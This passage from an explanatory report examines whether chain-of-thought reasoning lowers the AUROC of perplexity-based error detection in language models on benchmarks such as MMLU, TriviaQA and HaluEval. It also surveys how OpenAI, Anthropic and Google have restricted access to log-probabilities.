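|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 0.86 → 0.77 | 0.78 → 0.70 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.73 → 0.68 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.80 → 0.76 | 0.72 → 0.64 |

The signal became weaker in all six cases, but it didn't disappear. Before reasoning, DeepSeek's wrong answers on ARC-Challenge tended to have lower probabilities than its answers as a whole. After reasoning, both groups had similarly high probabilities.

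Reasoning also changed which answers were wrong. DeepSeek's error rate on MMLU fell from 45% to 23%, and the errors that reasoning corrected may have been the easiest to detect. If so, the AUROC could fall even if the probabilities of the remaining errors hadn't changed. Comparing the scores on questions that the model got wrong both times would show how much of the drop comes from reasoning itself. DeepSeek's baseline without reasoning is also artificial, because Cheng and colleagues had to force an empty reasoning section on a model trained to write out its reasoning.

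In a second experiment, the models answered in free text and Cheng and colleagues scored the responses by perplexity. They graded each answer against the reference both by matching text and by comparing meaning. The table shows the AUROC of perplexity without and with the same step-by-step instruction.

| Model | TriviaQA, text | TriviaQA, meaning | PopQA, text | PopQA, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
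| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.76 → 0.70 | 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.75 → 0.73 | 0.72 → 0.66 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.64 → 0.67 | 0.64 → 0.63 | 0.68 → 0.63 | 0.60 → 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.54 → 0.51 | 0.52 → 0.66 | 0.53 → 0.51 | 0.66 → 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.72 → 0.70 | 0.73 → 0.76 | 0.71 → 0.67 | 0.65 → 0.74 |

Cheng and colleagues also tried two other reasoning prompts and added questions from HaluEval, for a total of 36 comparisons per grading method. Perplexity's AUROC fell in 31 of them when they graded answers by matching text, but in only 15 when they graded by comparing meanings. The claim that reasoning makes errors harder to detect with perplexity therefore depends on how answers are graded.

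At least one of the two grading methods, exact text matching or comparison of meanings, is unreliable on the HaluEval questions. Step-by-step reasoning raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on them from 30% to 37% by text matching, but from 40% to 77% by meaning. Human annotators' judgments of 150 responses don't show which method to trust, since they correlated about equally well with both (0.69 for text matching and 0.68 for meaning).

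Methods that sample several responses capture more of the sum in the formula above, because each sample can contain different reasoning. In practice, this advantage was small. EigenScore, which measures how much 15 sampled responses differ in meaning, lost AUROC in 37 of the 72 comparisons, while perplexity lost AUROC in 46.

The multiple-choice results support the prediction that answer tokens become less informative after reasoning. However, Cheng and colleagues didn't test whether scoring the full reasoning works better than scoring the answer tokens on factual questions. The mathematical results may not carry over, because uncertainty can appear at many steps of a long calculation, while the reasoning about a trivia question may depend on a single recalled name.

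### Who can compute these scores

Anyone who runs a model with public weights can compute the token probabilities of its reasoning as well as its answer, but users of the newest commercial models often can't get probabilities even for the answer. The 2025 description of OpenAI's service as returning 20 log-probabilities per position no longer fits its latest models.

As of late November 2026, OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6.2* lists the settings that request log-probabilities as unsupported for both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Some earlier models returned log-probabilities when users switched reasoning off. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported getting them from several models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and the posted examples set the reasoning effort to "none". The thread also quotes an error message that log-probabilities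 "are not supported with reasoning models". Users can't get log-probabilities from GPT-6.2 by switching reasoning off, because OpenAI's guide tells developers who used "none" to choose "low" instead.

Anthropic lets developers call its Claude models through software written for OpenAI's service. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and doesn't return the model's reasoning. Anthropic's own interface can return a summary of the reasoning, but the summary doesn't contain the original tokens.

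In July 2025, Google added log-probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives to Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud service (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Google later withdrew them from newer models. When J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether their absence was a bug (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*), the reply was that the service was working as intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. The exchange doesn't cover Gemini 4.

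A user without these probabilities could have an open model score the commercial model's answer, but Manakul and colleagues found that another model's probabilities were barely better than guessing. Hidden reasoning makes this even harder, because the open model would have to score the answer without the text that led to it.
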